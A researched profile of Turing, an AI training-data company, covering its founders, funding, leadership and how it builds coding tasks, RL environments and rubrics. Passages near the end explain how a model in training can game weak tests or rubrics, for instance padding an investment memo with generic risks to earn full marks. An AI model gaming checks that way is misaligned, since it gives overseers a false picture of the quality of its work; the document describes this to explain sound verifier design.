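# Turing under Jonathan Siddharth and Vijay Krishnan: from hiring marketplace to AI training data

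## The founders, the hiring marketplace and who leads Turing now

Turing is a private company in San Francisco that makes data for training AI models. Jonathan Siddharth and Vijay Krishnan founded it in 2018 as a hiring marketplace, which found software engineers around the world, tested them and hired them out to companies by the month. Since 2022 it has also sold coding and reasoning data to frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models. It builds AI systems for large firms too, including banks and insurers. Siddharth is chief executive. Investors valued the company at $2.2 billion in March 2025, according to Burleigh (2025) in *The CEO of $2.2 billion AI company Turing can’t live without ChatGPT*. Much of the public record on Turing comes from the company itself, its investors or interviews with Siddharth.

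### From Stanford to Rover

Siddharth's first serious program was a neural network, software that learns from examples, which he trained to drive a simulated car. He started on it as a teenager, Burleigh reports, and he told the recruiting podcaster Chad Sowash, in *Turing.com CEO talks Remote First*, that he published a few papers on the subject at college. He went to Stanford for a master's degree in computer science because of its research on self-driving cars, but switched to search engines after he arrived. He interned in Yahoo's search relevance group and then worked on ranking results at Powerset, a search company that Microsoft later bought, according to Indiaspora's *Jonathan Siddharth*. Powerset specialised in natural-language search, which lets people ask questions in ordinary sentences. According to Turing's company history, he left a PhD track to start his first company.

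Krishnan earned a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay in 2005 and a master's from Stanford in 2007, according to *Vijay Krishnan* in The Official Board, a directory of executives. He worked at Yahoo as a senior data scientist and published on web search and data mining, according to ISG's speaker biography, *Vijay Krishnan*. He and Siddharth met at Stanford.

Their start-up began in 2008 as Infoaxe and later became Flipora. The founders renamed it Rover when they launched a mobile app. It recommended web content based on each user's interests. According to IIT Bay Area's *Vijay Krishnan*, it reached 40 million registered users. Burleigh reports that the pair turned down early offers from buyers including Google and Twitter.

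Siddharth says Rover nearly failed in 2012. It was growing fast on the web, but every investor he met wanted to see a mobile app, and it had none. He tried to recruit iPhone engineers from Google, Facebook and Apple, but they all refused. So he and Krishnan hired engineers in Ukraine, Poland and Serbia, a choice he describes as controversial at the time. That team built the app, Apple singled it out as one of the best for content recommendations, and Rover then got its funding. Siddharth told Sowash that this was the biggest lesson of his first company and that he built his second on it.

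Revcontent, a company that places recommended links on publishers' sites, announced the purchase of Rover in February 2017 (Indiaspora dates it to 2016). According to Revcontent's release, Rover had raised about $7 million. Revcontent's chief executive, John Lemp, told the news site TechCrunch that the price was "north of $30 million" in cash and stock, a figure that Band of Angels' *Portfolio News* and The Hindu repeated. Krishnan became Revcontent's senior vice president of data science. Siddharth took time off, and in 2018 he and Krishnan started Turing in the Palo Alto office of the venture firm Foundation Capital, according to the firm's *How to Build Artificial Superintelligence*. The name honours the computer scientist Alan Turing, and Siddharth admitted to Sowash that it was also a web address they could afford.

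### How the marketplace worked

In about spring 2022, Siddharth explained the business to Sowash, illustrating the first step with a hypothetical request from Johnson & Johnson, a client. If the company wanted 50 good developers in Latin America who write Go, a programming language, it would have to consider between 500 and 5,000 candidates, which is more than most companies can manage in a region where they have never recruited. Turing built the pool of candidates in advance. According to the milestones in Turing's *AI powered, human led*, some 250,000 developers had signed up by May 2020 and more than three million by August 2023.

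Turing then used software to test candidates against the standard that Silicon Valley employers set. A hiring manager in California can learn little from the CV of an engineer in São Paulo who has no Stanford degree and has never worked at Google, even if she is excellent. The tests spared the client's own engineers most of the interviewing. Siddharth said that on marketplaces without such tests, a client might interview 30 or 40 people to find one.

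A typical client wanted five developers at the level of a technical lead who knew specific front-end and back-end tools. Turing used machine learning to find matches in its pool, then provided software for managing the work remotely. Managers of remote teams struggle with time zones and often cannot tell whether someone is working on the right thing, and clients worry about security. Siddharth named OpenAI as a customer with security concerns, so OpenAI was already hiring engineers through Turing.

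The client paid a monthly rate for each developer. Turing asked developers how much pay it would take for them to leave their current jobs, and they usually wanted 20 to 30 percent more than they were earning. The developer received the full amount, and Turing charged the client a further sum on top. Siddharth insisted that Turing was neither a staffing firm nor a marketplace, and called it a "talent cloud", by analogy with renting servers from Amazon. Less than a minute later he conceded that "the business model is a staffing business model". Turing differed from other staffing firms in how much of the work it tried to automate with software.

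Sowash argued that if engineers name their own price, women will probably earn less than men for the same job, and he suggested publishing aggregate rates. Siddharth replied that Turing had no data to support this suspicion. He added that nobody would join without a raise. That may well be true, but two engineers can both get a raise and still earn unequal pay for equal work. Turing also adjusted pay for location. When the client's price is fixed, an engineer who asks for less leaves Turing a wider margin, so the company had little financial reason to correct a low bid.

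### Krishnan, Kamar and the post of chief technology officer

Krishnan was chief technology officer while Turing built this system. ISG lists his specialities as personalised search, content recommendation and predicting which advertisements people will click. This background suited the work, because ranking engineers for a job is similar to ranking articles for a reader. *Vijay Krishna* [sic], a profile by the investor WestBridge Capital, traces the idea for Turing to what both founders learned about vetting engineers for distributed teams. WestBridge also reports that he advises would-be founders to ask how big and how valuable the market is, and what makes them in particular suited to the company. Turing described him as co-founder and CTO when it announced that his old university had given him its Young Alumni Achiever Award. There is little public information about which parts of the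 system he designed himself.

On 1 September 2026 Turing (2026) named Ece Kamar to the post. Kamar has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and spent more than 20 years at Microsoft. Her last role there was running AI Frontiers, a Microsoft Research lab that works on new models and AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). At Turing she leads technology and research strategy for its frontier-lab and corporate businesses. Her responsibilities include new research on how agents work with each other and with people.

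Krishnan's name does not appear in the announcement, which gives Siddharth the title "CEO and founder". No available source gives a date or a reason for the change in Krishnan's role, or describes what he does now. The scattered listings conflict:

| Source | Date | Chief technology officer |
|---|---|---|
| The Org | copy from March 2026 | Anshul Bhagi |
| The Official Board | April 2026 | Vijay Krishnan |
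| Turing | September 2026 | Ece Kamar |
| WestBridge Capital | copy from November 2026 | Vijay Krishnan |
| Exa | December 2026 | both Krishnan and Kamar |

Turing's own release is the only one of these sources that is very reliable. The Org's *Anshul Bhagi* and the Official Board entry are directory pages, Exa's *Turing Executives* (2026) is a list that software compiles from the web, and investors are often slow to update their profiles. If the Bhagi entry is right, Krishnan had given up the post months before Kamar arrived. There are earlier signs that Krishnan had a smaller public role. The company page with milestones up to August 2023 credits both co-founders with the idea for Turing but omits Krishnan from its list of eight leaders, and the company history of May 2026 names only Siddharth as founder. None of this shows that the two quarrelled. Sowash's co-host introduced Siddharth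 as "CEO and founder" in 2022, when Krishnan's position was not in doubt.

Kamar was one of several senior hires that year. In July Turing (2026) made Robin Bordoli president and global chief revenue officer, in charge of sales to both kinds of customer. The company also filled two security posts, which fits its handling of competing labs' unreleased plans. Less than a week after Bordoli's appointment, Turing (2026) named Assaf Keren, a former security chief at PayPal and Qualtrics, as chief trust officer, and in September Turing (2026) added Patrick McKinney as chief information security officer.

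### How Siddharth runs the company

The best account of Siddharth's methods comes from Foundation Capital, which has a stake in his success. In the firm's *The new rules for startup CEOs*, he says he hires "less for experience, more for exceptional ability" and looks for "raw founder energy". Turing may pass over a polished veteran for someone hungrier. He believes a chief executive has to push people hard and has trained himself to do it. He says each tense meeting raises his tolerance for the next. The firm's podcast episode with him has chapters on daily stand-up meetings (short sessions where each person reports progress and obstacles), flat organisations and "confrontational energy", which it links to the software executive Frank Slootman. He has also given other chief executives a talk on getting rid of one-to-one meetings. *CEO Teachings*, an index of such talks, includes his and favours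 dropping the meetings because doing so forces people to raise problems in front of the group and saves the chief executive 10 to 15 hours a week.

Foundation Capital also reports that there is only one layer of managers between Siddharth and every entry-level engineer, and that those managers write code. This is hard to take literally, because Turing described itself in about 2023 as a fully remote company of more than 500 people and has since hired a president and a new chief technology officer. Either the teams are very large or the claim covers only part of the company.

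Some of the pressure now comes through an AI agent that Siddharth built. It reads the company's sales records, project trackers, chat messages and meeting transcripts and drafts him a weekly briefing. When he asked which part of the lab business was growing fastest, the agent wrote a short program to analyse the sales data and drew a chart. He corrects it when it misreads something. He can now ask in executive meetings why a given project is two weeks late, and he says the meetings have become "way more intense". In The Neon Show's *Why Coding is the Fastest Path to AGI*, a 2026 interview, he says he wants everyone to work "agent first, human second", meaning that AI produces the first version of any piece of work, and people supply the instructions, check the result and ask for changes. His head of investor relations, for example, should not draft a board presentation himself.

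One chapter of the Foundation Capital episode is titled "Why work-life balance is a false dichotomy", and Siddharth's own life fits the title. He told Burleigh that he had taken no more than two weeks off in seven years, and worked during those, although Turing offers unlimited leave. But he also said that people need regular time away, and that his own habit is unsustainable and not one he should model for his staff. Employees who hear the first message at a stand-up every day may not give much weight to what he says about time off.

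Neither Burleigh nor Foundation Capital quotes anyone who works for him. The closest evidence of what staff think is a 2023 award for Bay Area workplaces from Comparably, a site that collects employees' ratings. Turing chose to display the award, which predates the AI agent and the 2026 management team.

### How a model learns to code

In 2022 OpenAI asked Turing for data to teach its models to code, which gave the engineers in Turing's pool a second kind of work. Their contribution depends on the stage of training. One small repair can illustrate each stage: fixing a hotel booking program that counts one night too few whenever a stay includes 29 February.

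In pre-training, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous collection of text, including public code. At every point the model predicts the next word or fragment, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the correct continuation more likely. After processing many date calculations, the model can complete a half-written one, but it cannot yet do what a user asks. Given the hotel's complaint about 29 February, it might continue with another complaint, as a page on a help forum would. Siddharth describes a model at this stage as an autocompleter that does not know how to follow instructions.

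In supervised fine-tuning, people show the model how to answer requests. An engineer writes the hotel's request and a good reply, which contains the corrected code and a sentence on what was wrong. After training on many such pairs, the model answers requests the same way. Siddharth credits this stage with turning GPT-3 into ChatGPT. But because the model learns to imitate good replies, it can produce one that looks right while the night count is still wrong.

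Reinforcement learning deals with that weakness by judging results. The model receives the faulty booking program and tries to repair it, usually many times. Some attempts fix how the program handles February, while others introduce errors in March. An attempt that works earns a reward, and training makes the steps that led to it more likely. For long tasks, Siddharth says, the model usually also needs smaller rewards along the way. He thinks coding models improved so quickly partly because a computer can check code automatically.

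An RL environment, or RL gym, combines a task with a place to work on it and a way to score the result. Each of Turing's environments contains prompts, verifiers and seed data, according to its *Expert RL Environments Built for Frontier Standards*. In the hotel example, the prompt is the complaint about 29 February. The seed data is a copy of the faulty booking program, on a simulated computer where the model can open files and run code. The verifier is a set of tests that count the nights for stays in leap years and ordinary years. If a program has no such tests, someone has to create ones that a wrong repair would fail.

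## How Turing came to sell training data, and who paid for it

In early 2022 Siddharth drove from Palo Alto to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, expecting to pitch Turing's engineers. Instead he met a room full of AI researchers who wanted data, according to the news site Semafor. OpenAI had found that its language model reasoned better when the training text included some code, so the researchers wanted as much good code as they could get. They asked whether Siddharth could recruit a large number of programmers to complete specific software tasks, so that OpenAI could train its next model on the results. He remembers "a crazy high spike" in how much data they wanted and how fast they wanted it.

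Siddharth told The Neon Show that he doesn't know for certain why OpenAI chose Turing, which was not a data company at the time. He thinks OpenAI needed excellent programmers quickly, and Turing already had software to find and test them. The early tasks were fairly simple Python programs, like those candidates write in job interviews. Turing also looked for weaknesses in the models and produced data to correct them. Siddharth declined to say more about what OpenAI ordered.

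### Which model the code was for

Accounts differ on which model the code was for. According to Semafor, OpenAI wanted it for GPT-4, when its current model was GPT-3, but Turing's work also played an important part in ChatGPT. The Neon Show's producers name ChatGPT in the episode notes. Siddharth says in the interview that OpenAI came "when they were training GPT-3". That seems inconsistent with a meeting in 2022, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020. He probably means the improved versions known as GPT-3.5, one of which ran ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Code that Turing's programmers wrote during 2022 could have gone into both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the accounts may all be roughly right, but none of them comes from OpenAI.

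Semafor's source for the claim about ChatGPT is an unnamed former OpenAI employee with knowledge of the matter. The named sources who praise Turing have invested in it. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, called the change of business "very impressive". He invested in Turing's first announced round and sat on OpenAI's board, so he had an interest in both seller and customer, though Semafor says he neither took part in the first meeting nor knew of it. Siddharth has also served on Quora's board, according to his biography on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources. Foundation Capital, which led that first round, writes that if readers have noticed AI improving at coding or reasoning, Turing probably contributed. None of these sources compares a model trained with Turing's data to one trained without it.

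Google's behaviour is better evidence. Several of its AI managers met Siddharth one autumn, probably in 2023, and asked whether Turing's programmers could teach Google's models to code, as the technology news site The Information reported. They wanted to know whether it would take 500, 800 or 1,000 programmers, and how soon they could start. The managers were in a hurry because they had learned that OpenAI had been using Turing's programmers for more than a year. This account rests on one person who heard the discussion and does not prove that the data worked. But Google had no obvious reason to flatter Turing, and it did become a customer.

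Other labs followed, and by March 2025 the customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Turing closes $111M investment* (2025). Later that year Sourcery's *Inside The $2.2B AI Research Accelerator*, an interview on a show that Turing sponsors, also named Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon.

### Funding rounds and valuations

Investors had put more than $130 million into Turing before it sold any training data. They were betting on remote work, which the pandemic had made normal.

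| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2020 | $14 million | Foundation Capital | not given |
| Series B | December 2020 | $32 million | WestBridge Capital | not given |
| Series D | December 2021 | $87 million | WestBridge Capital | about $1.1 billion |
| Series E | March 2025 | $111 million | Khazanah Nasional | $2.2 billion |

Turing's website now shows a 2025 date on the company's first two funding announcements, including *Turing Announces $14 Million Seed Round led by Foundation Capital* (Starr, 2025). BigDATAwire's *Turing.com Announces $14M Seed Funding Round Led by Foundation Capital* (2020) and HR Tech Feed's *Remote Work Platform Turing.com Announces $32-Million in Funding* (2020) show the original dates. At the Series B, the company said its revenue had grown from $700,000 to $12 million in 14 months. WestBridge, which led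 that round and the next, had earlier backed large outsourcing firms such as Cognizant. Khazanah is Malaysia's sovereign wealth fund.

Accounts of Turing's funding leave gaps at the Series A and Series C. Siddharth's (2025) *Hello Remote-First World. Turing Is Now a Unicorn!* goes from the Series B to the Series D without mentioning a Series C. Sacra's analyst profile, *Turing*, mentions a Series A but gives no amount or date. In a repost of its Series B announcement, Turing (2025) said it had raised nearly $50 million as of that round. The seed round and Series B account for $46 million of that, so any Series A must have been very small.

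The totals do not match either. The four rounds add up to $244 million, but Turing gave its total as $225 million when it announced the Series E. Sacra describes the $225 million as "primary equity", meaning money investors paid the company for new shares, so some of the announced money may have gone to existing shareholders selling theirs. Turing also described the $111 million as "committed capital", which investors have promised but may not yet have paid. Either could explain the gap, but both explanations are guesses.

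Siddharth's biography on Qwoted gives a much larger figure, describing Turing's last round as "at a $4 billion valuation cap". That figure dates from December 2021, when Turing (2021) announced the Series D and said it had since opened a SAFE with that cap. A SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, is a contract in which an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. Until then the investor owns no part of the company, as the US securities regulator, the SEC, warns in *Be Cautious of SAFEs in Crowdfunding*.

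The cap is the highest valuation at which the investor's money can turn into shares. If Turing's next round had valued it at $8 billion, SAFE investors would have received shares as if the company were worth $4 billion, getting twice as many per dollar as new investors. If the round had valued it below $4 billion, the cap would not have applied, and they would have paid the same price as everyone else. These are the standard terms in the *Quick Start Guide* from Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that introduced the SAFE. An investor can therefore accept a $4 billion cap without believing that the company is worth $4 billion. The next priced round that Turing announced, the Series E, valued it at $2.2 billion, so the cap had no effect if Turing's SAFE followed the standard form.

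Turing said that its annualized revenue run rate (ARR), which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $167 million when investors priced the round. The $2.2 billion valuation was about 13 times that figure. A later post from Turing (2025) says that the valuation was based on revenue from the third quarter of 2024. SiliconANGLE reported that by the time of the announcement, the company was giving its ARR as $300 million, three times the figure of a year earlier, and describing itself as profitable. The valuation was only about 7 times the new ARR. The first ratio is the better guide to what investors thought of Turing, because the second compares an old price with new revenue.

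A rise from $167 million to $300 million in about half a year is an increase of 80 percent. A run rate can rise that fast if a few labs place big orders, and it can fall again when they finish. People also tend to mislabel run rates when they repeat them. Latka's *Turing revenue, valuation & funding*, a database entry, lists $300 million as annual revenue for 2024. If the run rate was still $167 million in the third quarter, the company almost certainly earned much less than $300 million that year. Sacra treats the $300 million as a run rate and estimates that the run rate was about $120 million at the end of 2023, which would mean it grew to two and a half times that level.

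Several databases also credit Turing with money that belongs to a different company. StartupIntros (2025) lists a $97 million debt round for "Turing" on 21 November 2025, led by Global Brain and JIC Venture Growth Investments, with Mizuho Bank among the investors. Four days earlier, Saha (2025) had reported that a Japanese self-driving start-up called Turing had raised ¥15.27 billion, or $98.6 million. The same two firms led the share sale and Mizuho arranged the loans, so this is clearly the same round. StartupIntros gives a total of $376.9 million on one copy of its page and $495.9 million on another, and it lists the Californian company's seed round under the same name. Bitscale's *Turing* lists $319.3 million for the Californian company. Without the $97 million, its figure would be about $222 million, close to the official total, so Bitscale has probably made the same mistake. The confusion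 may well continue, because the Japanese company raised another $79 million in July 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Japanese Startup TURING Aims to Launch AMD-Powered Robotaxi Software by 2028* (2026).

### Turing beside Mercor and Snorkel

Latka updated its entry on Turing on 10 November 2026, but its latest figures were still the December 2024 revenue and the March 2025 valuation. TrueUp, another database, also dates the last round to March 2025. Two rivals, Mercor and Snorkel AI, have published more recent numbers. Mercor started in 2023 and supplies labs with experts and specialised data. Snorkel AI came out of Stanford's AI lab in 2019.

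| Company | ARR | Valuation | Valuation divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | $300 million (March 2025) | $2.2 billion (March 2025) | about 7 |
| Snorkel | $375 million (September 2026) | $3.5 billion (September 2026) | about 9 |
| Mercor | $2 billion (2026) | $10 billion at its last round | 5 |

The Snorkel figures come from Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, and the Mercor figures come from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, which relies largely on Bloomberg's reporting. Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, which would be 10 times its ARR.

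At the end of 2024, Turing was far ahead of Mercor, whose run rate Sacra puts at roughly $50 million, a sixth of Turing's, although investors valued the two companies almost equally. Mercor's run rate has since grown about 40-fold, doubling in the four months before its chief executive announced that it had reached $2 billion. Snorkel, which used to sell software that helped developers label their own data, began selling finished datasets in 2025. It says this business grew more than 18-fold in a little under a year.

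Turing may have grown quickly too. It publicised its revenue in March 2025, and the databases have no newer figure. That is a reason to suspect slower growth, but a weak one, because private companies often don't disclose their revenue.

The run rates also overstate what these companies keep. Mercor's contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70 percent of what it bills, which leaves $600 million to $800 million a year from a $2 billion run rate. Turing also pays its workers out of its revenue, but its funding announcements don't give the percentage, so its margin could be much better or worse than Mercor's.

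### "Switzerland" and its largest customers

In June 2025 Meta invested in Scale AI, which competed with Turing to supply data to labs. A lab that orders training data reveals where its models are weak and what it hopes to build next, so Meta's rivals had good reason to avoid a supplier in which Meta held a large stake. On 16 June, in *Turing Is Switzerland*, Siddharth (2025) put Meta's investment at $14.8 billion and offered Turing as the neutral alternative, writing that it works "for every lab, never against one". Turing used the slogan again as the title of its podcast's first episode. Sourcery's host put the revenue that Scale had left for others at $1 billion or more.

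The claim is mostly true of Turing's ownership. None of the investors that Turing named in its Series D and Series E announcements is a frontier lab. The closest connection is D'Angelo, who sits on OpenAI's board, but his personal stake in Turing is very different from the stake Meta bought in Scale. Siddharth's statement that Turing has been neutral "from day one" is harder to support, since the company sold no data to labs in its first four years.

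Neutrality in the fuller sense also depends on who pays Turing. Sacra's analysts warn that Turing's fastest-growing revenue comes from a small number of labs. If those labs make more of their own data or cut their budgets, Turing could lose lab revenue faster than its older hiring business could replace it. A supplier that relies on a few customers will find it hard to treat them all equally. If two labs want the same 500 programmers in the same month, the one that spends more will probably get them. How serious this is depends on each lab's share of Turing's revenue, which neither Sacra nor Turing gives.

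The rest of the industry has the same problem. The Information has reported, based on company documents, that Mercor's growth relies on the biggest AI companies. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a security breach, and Meta suspended its work with the company indefinitely. Mercor kept OpenAI and Anthropic as customers and continued to grow, so a data company can survive losing a very large customer, at least while its other customers are increasing their spending.

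### Building AI systems for large companies

Turing's second main business, which it calls Turing Intelligence, builds AI systems for large companies in finance, healthcare, retail, car-making and other industries. In *Enterprise Superintelligence Will Be Won on the Data and Deployment Loop*, Siddharth (2026) describes software for particular professions, such as portfolio managers, lawyers and the people who run clinical trials. Turing connects a lab's model to the client's data and tools, then adds tests and points at which a person must approve the result. The client can usually switch to another lab's model. According to Sacra, Turing built a system to help an insurer with underwriting (deciding whom to insure and at what price), then turned it into a product it could sell to others. Turing also still places engineers with hundreds of start-ups.

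Siddharth argues for having both businesses because each improves the other. For example, if an asset manager's AI agent drafted investment memos but kept missing debts that companies disclose only in footnotes, Turing's engineers could notice the problem, and the company could build several hundred practice tasks around invented accounts with such debts. It could sell the tasks to the labs, whose next models would miss fewer of them. Turing could then give the asset manager's agent harder work, and its engineers would find out where the new model fails. Siddharth says that ordinary data companies never see how models perform in real firms, while consultancies that install AI cannot get what they learn into training.

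The idea is plausible, because people who have watched a model fail at a real job should be able to write better tasks than people who have to guess. But Siddharth gives no example, in the essay or on The Neon Show, of a failure at a client that led to new training data and then to a better model. An example with before-and-after scores would make the claim much stronger.

Clients may also wonder who benefits from Turing's work for them. Siddharth told Sourcery's audience that for a company "your data is your moat", meaning that competitors cannot copy it. He says that Turing learns from its corporate work where models fall short, which is different from passing on a client's files. Even so, if Turing uses what it learned at one asset manager to improve a model that every asset manager can rent, the first client has helped its competitors.

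The labs can run the loop without Turing, because they train the models and increasingly install them at large companies themselves. Siddharth acknowledged on The Neon Show that OpenAI and Anthropic, like Turing, are hiring engineers to work inside clients' businesses. He said that Turing would not build its own model because "we don't want to compete with our customers", but it already competes with them for corporate work. Sacra's analysts think this could squeeze Turing out, because the labs are also forming alliances with consultancies that large companies already know, such as Accenture and McKinsey. Siddharth is betting that there will be enough work for everyone, because fitting a model into a company is slow. Someone has to watch how people do their jobs, retrain them and make sure the new system is secure.

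## How Turing makes coding and reasoning data

Turing's early reasoning data consisted of written conversations. Semafor reported that when a lab wanted its model to get better at a subject, Turing hired hundreds of experts, from neuroscientists with PhDs to salespeople who could analyse a forecast. Each expert wrote both sides of a conversation. A chemist might ask about a specific molecule, write the answer, ask a follow-up question and continue for about ten exchanges. A project could produce thousands of these conversations, which the industry calls multi-turn data, and labs used them for supervised fine-tuning.

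The follow-up questions matter because a good reply has to build on what came before. For example, after explaining why a drug irritates the stomach, the chemist might ask how to alter the molecule to prevent it. The lab hopes the model will learn the underlying chemistry and apply it to molecules that no expert wrote about.

The news site Techsoma reports that, according to Turing, one complex annotation can cost hundreds of dollars. It also reports that Meta used more than 10 million human annotations to train its Llama 3 models. At $100 each, those would have cost more than $1 billion, so most annotations must cost far less than Turing's complex ones.

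### From a programmer's change to a training task

Turing now also makes tasks that a model attempts by itself. On The Neon Show, Siddharth described how it makes coding tasks. Turing's software collects public repositories (projects' code and its change history) from GitHub, the main website for sharing code. The company also buys private code from start-ups and other firms. It runs the programs and looks for pull requests (changes that programmers proposed to a project) that today's best models try and fail to reproduce. If a project has no tests for the change, Turing writes them.

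Poor tests can accept a wrong repair or reject a correct one. In the hotel booking program that miscounts stays over 29 February, a model might add a night to every stay that runs from February into March. If the tests cover only leap years, this wrong repair passes. A test that looks for a function called "count_nights", on the other hand, would fail a correct repair that uses another name. Either mistake would reward the wrong behaviour in training, so Turing tries to remove both.

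Private code kept on a start-up's own servers is also much less likely to be in a model's pre-training data. The solution to a public task may be in that data, in which case the model can reproduce it from memory. This is a well-known problem with SWE-bench, a popular benchmark built from real bug reports. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), a paper on whether models have learned SWE-bench or memorised it, cites an OpenAI article explaining why the checked version of the benchmark no longer measures frontier coding ability.

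### SWE-Bench++

In *SWE-Bench++*, Wang, Ramalho and colleagues (2025) describe an automated pipeline much like Siddharth's, but only for public code. All nine authors worked at Turing. They wanted a method that would work for thousands of projects in many programming languages, whereas the original SWE-bench covers 12 projects, all in Python.

They started with 137,048 pull requests from active, fairly popular GitHub projects with more than 10,000 lines of code. Each pull request had to resolve a problem that someone had reported in writing, because that report becomes the model's instructions. The pull request also had to include changes to the project's tests.

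The software then had to get each old project running again. This is difficult because a program may need particular versions of many other programs. A language model identified what to install and filled in a template. If the build failed, the model used the error message to try again, up to five times. The success rate was 41 percent for Python and 9.5 percent for C.

Next, the software ran the tests on the old code, on the old code with the new tests added, and on the finished change. A useful test fails before the programmer's change and passes after it. Tests that pass both times are also worth keeping because they catch a model that fixes one thing and breaks another. When a change adds a feature, the new tests often refer to code that doesn't exist yet, so the old project won't build. Earlier pipelines discarded these cases as errors, but Turing's keeps them and treats the failed build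 as confirmation that the feature was missing. In a sample of 488 tasks, 38.5 percent came from requests for new features, compared with about 9 percent in SWE-bench.

Only 28,513 pull requests got this far. The pipeline then built each environment three times, tested the programmer's own solution three times, and dropped tasks whose results varied. An AI judge compared the tests with the written report. If a test relied on a name that the report didn't mention, the software added the name to the instructions. These steps left 11,133 tasks from 3,971 projects in 11 languages, about 8 percent of the original pull requests. Each task took about 67 minutes to process. Turing also recruited 82 people to check tasks that strong models had failed.

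The authors tried nine models on 1,782 of the tasks. They used a measure called pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. The table shows four of the results:

| Model | Overall score in the paper | Weighted average of its language scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 | 34.6% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.9% | 9.9% |

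The last column is the average of the paper's scores for each language, weighted by the number of tasks in that language. It should match the overall score, but for GPT-4o it is far off. GPT-4o's overall score is higher than its score in every language except PHP, which supplied only 100 of the 1,782 tasks. The paper doesn't explain this. The four models rank in the same order by either measure, but the exact figures are not reliable. All nine models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do much better.

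Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed one of these tasks, which involved yamllint, a tool that checks the formatting of configuration files. A user had pointed out that text running over several lines needs quotation marks only if at least one line ends in a backslash. Claude wrote a comment that described this rule correctly, but its code treated all text over several lines as needing quotation marks, an error that someone skimming the code could easily have missed.

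Wang and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't make code good. A repair can pass and still be slow or hard to maintain, and a wrong repair can pass if the original programmers wrote few tests. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing each model only on changes made after its training data ends, to reduce the risk of memorised answers. This helps, but similar code may have appeared elsewhere before that date.

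### Why a task has to be the right difficulty

Siddharth says a task that is too easy or too hard teaches a model nothing, and he puts the useful range at "usually like 20 to 40 percent". He doesn't say what the percentage measures, but he probably means the share of attempts in which the model succeeds.

The reason is clearest in a common kind of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The model tries the task, say, eight times, and training favours the attempts that did better than the average. If two attempts succeed and six fail, training favours the two successes. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every attempt is average and the model has nothing to learn from.

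If the model succeeds 30 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight fail is 0.7 to the power of eight, or about 6 percent. The chance that all eight succeed is close to zero, so about 94 percent of the time there is a mix of successes and failures. If the model's success rate is 2 percent or 98 percent, the chance of a mix falls to about 15 percent, and the lab wastes most of the computing time it spends on the task.

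By this calculation the best rate would be 50 percent, which gives a mix more than 99 percent of the time. Siddharth's range is lower, perhaps because models improve during training. A task that starts at 30 percent stays useful longer than one that starts at 50. Other developers also control difficulty. *Tmax* (2026) describes 13,565 RL environments for agents that use a computer's command line, whose difficulty was set as the tasks were generated. All of them are public, so labs can get some environments of this kind for free.

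Turing emphasizes "model-breaking" data, a term Siddharth used on Sourcery, but a model would learn very little from comparing its attempts at a task if they all failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all ten attempts at nearly two-thirds of the SWE-Bench++ tasks. To make use of tasks like these, Turing's researchers used software that took the names of important functions from the correct solution and gave them to the model as hints. With hints and repeated attempts, the success rate rose from about zero to about 70 percent. Another model then rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of the hints, and the researchers used the successful attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.

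In such training examples, the solver may go straight to the right function for no visible reason. The researchers discarded examples in which the hints showed up in the solver's actions, and human reviewers looked for attempts that relied too much on the hints.

The researchers also tested whether training on Turing's examples helps. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, on about 5,000 artificial examples from another project, and it solved 5 of the 300 tasks in a separate benchmark. It solved 11 when they added 145 of Turing's examples, 6 with 200, and 20 with 800, so a difference of a few tasks may be chance. A larger version of the model went from 12 to 25, but the researchers also doubled the number of artificial examples for that run.

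This is better evidence than the praise from Turing's investors, because it compares a model with and without Turing's data. It suggests the data helps a weak model a little. The best result was only about 8 percent of the benchmark, and the experiment did not measure how much Turing's data improves a frontier model.

### Work that no test can check

Automatic tests can check the hotel's booking program, but not a board presentation or an investment memo. Siddharth's answer is a rubric, a written list of criteria.

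*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a paper by another team, shows what rubrics can look like. People wrote a separate rubric for each task, and every criterion had a weight and a yes-or-no answer. General tasks had about 10 criteria each, and expert tasks in science and mathematics had 18. A language model can go through the list and add up the points, which is much cheaper than having an expert grade every attempt.

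Training rewards whatever earns points, even when the work is poor. Suppose a rubric for an investment memo gives points for reporting three years of revenue, naming three risks and recommending a price. A model could get full marks for risks by naming competition, regulation and interest rates, which are risks for almost any company, yet miss that the company's largest customer can leave next year. Over thousands of attempts, training would favour memos that satisfy the rubric with as little analysis as possible.

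An expert who had read the company's contracts could add a criterion about that customer. This would fix only one memo. The next company will have a different weakness, so someone with experience has to study each case. Rubrics therefore take more expert time than tests that a project's programmers have already written. Turing hasn't published figures on how often its rubrics give high marks to poor work.

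### Copied software and ALAN

Many office tasks involve clicking through software, and a lab can't let a half-trained agent make thousands of attempts in a real company's accounts. Siddharth wrote in 2025 that Turing builds copies of software interfaces for agents to train on. If an agent deletes every customer record in a copy, the lab can reset the copy. *EntWorld* (2026), by another team, takes the same approach. It runs each copied business website in its own isolated container and sets the reward by fixed rules. But an agent can learn quirks of a copy, such as pages that always load instantly, and then fail on the real program.

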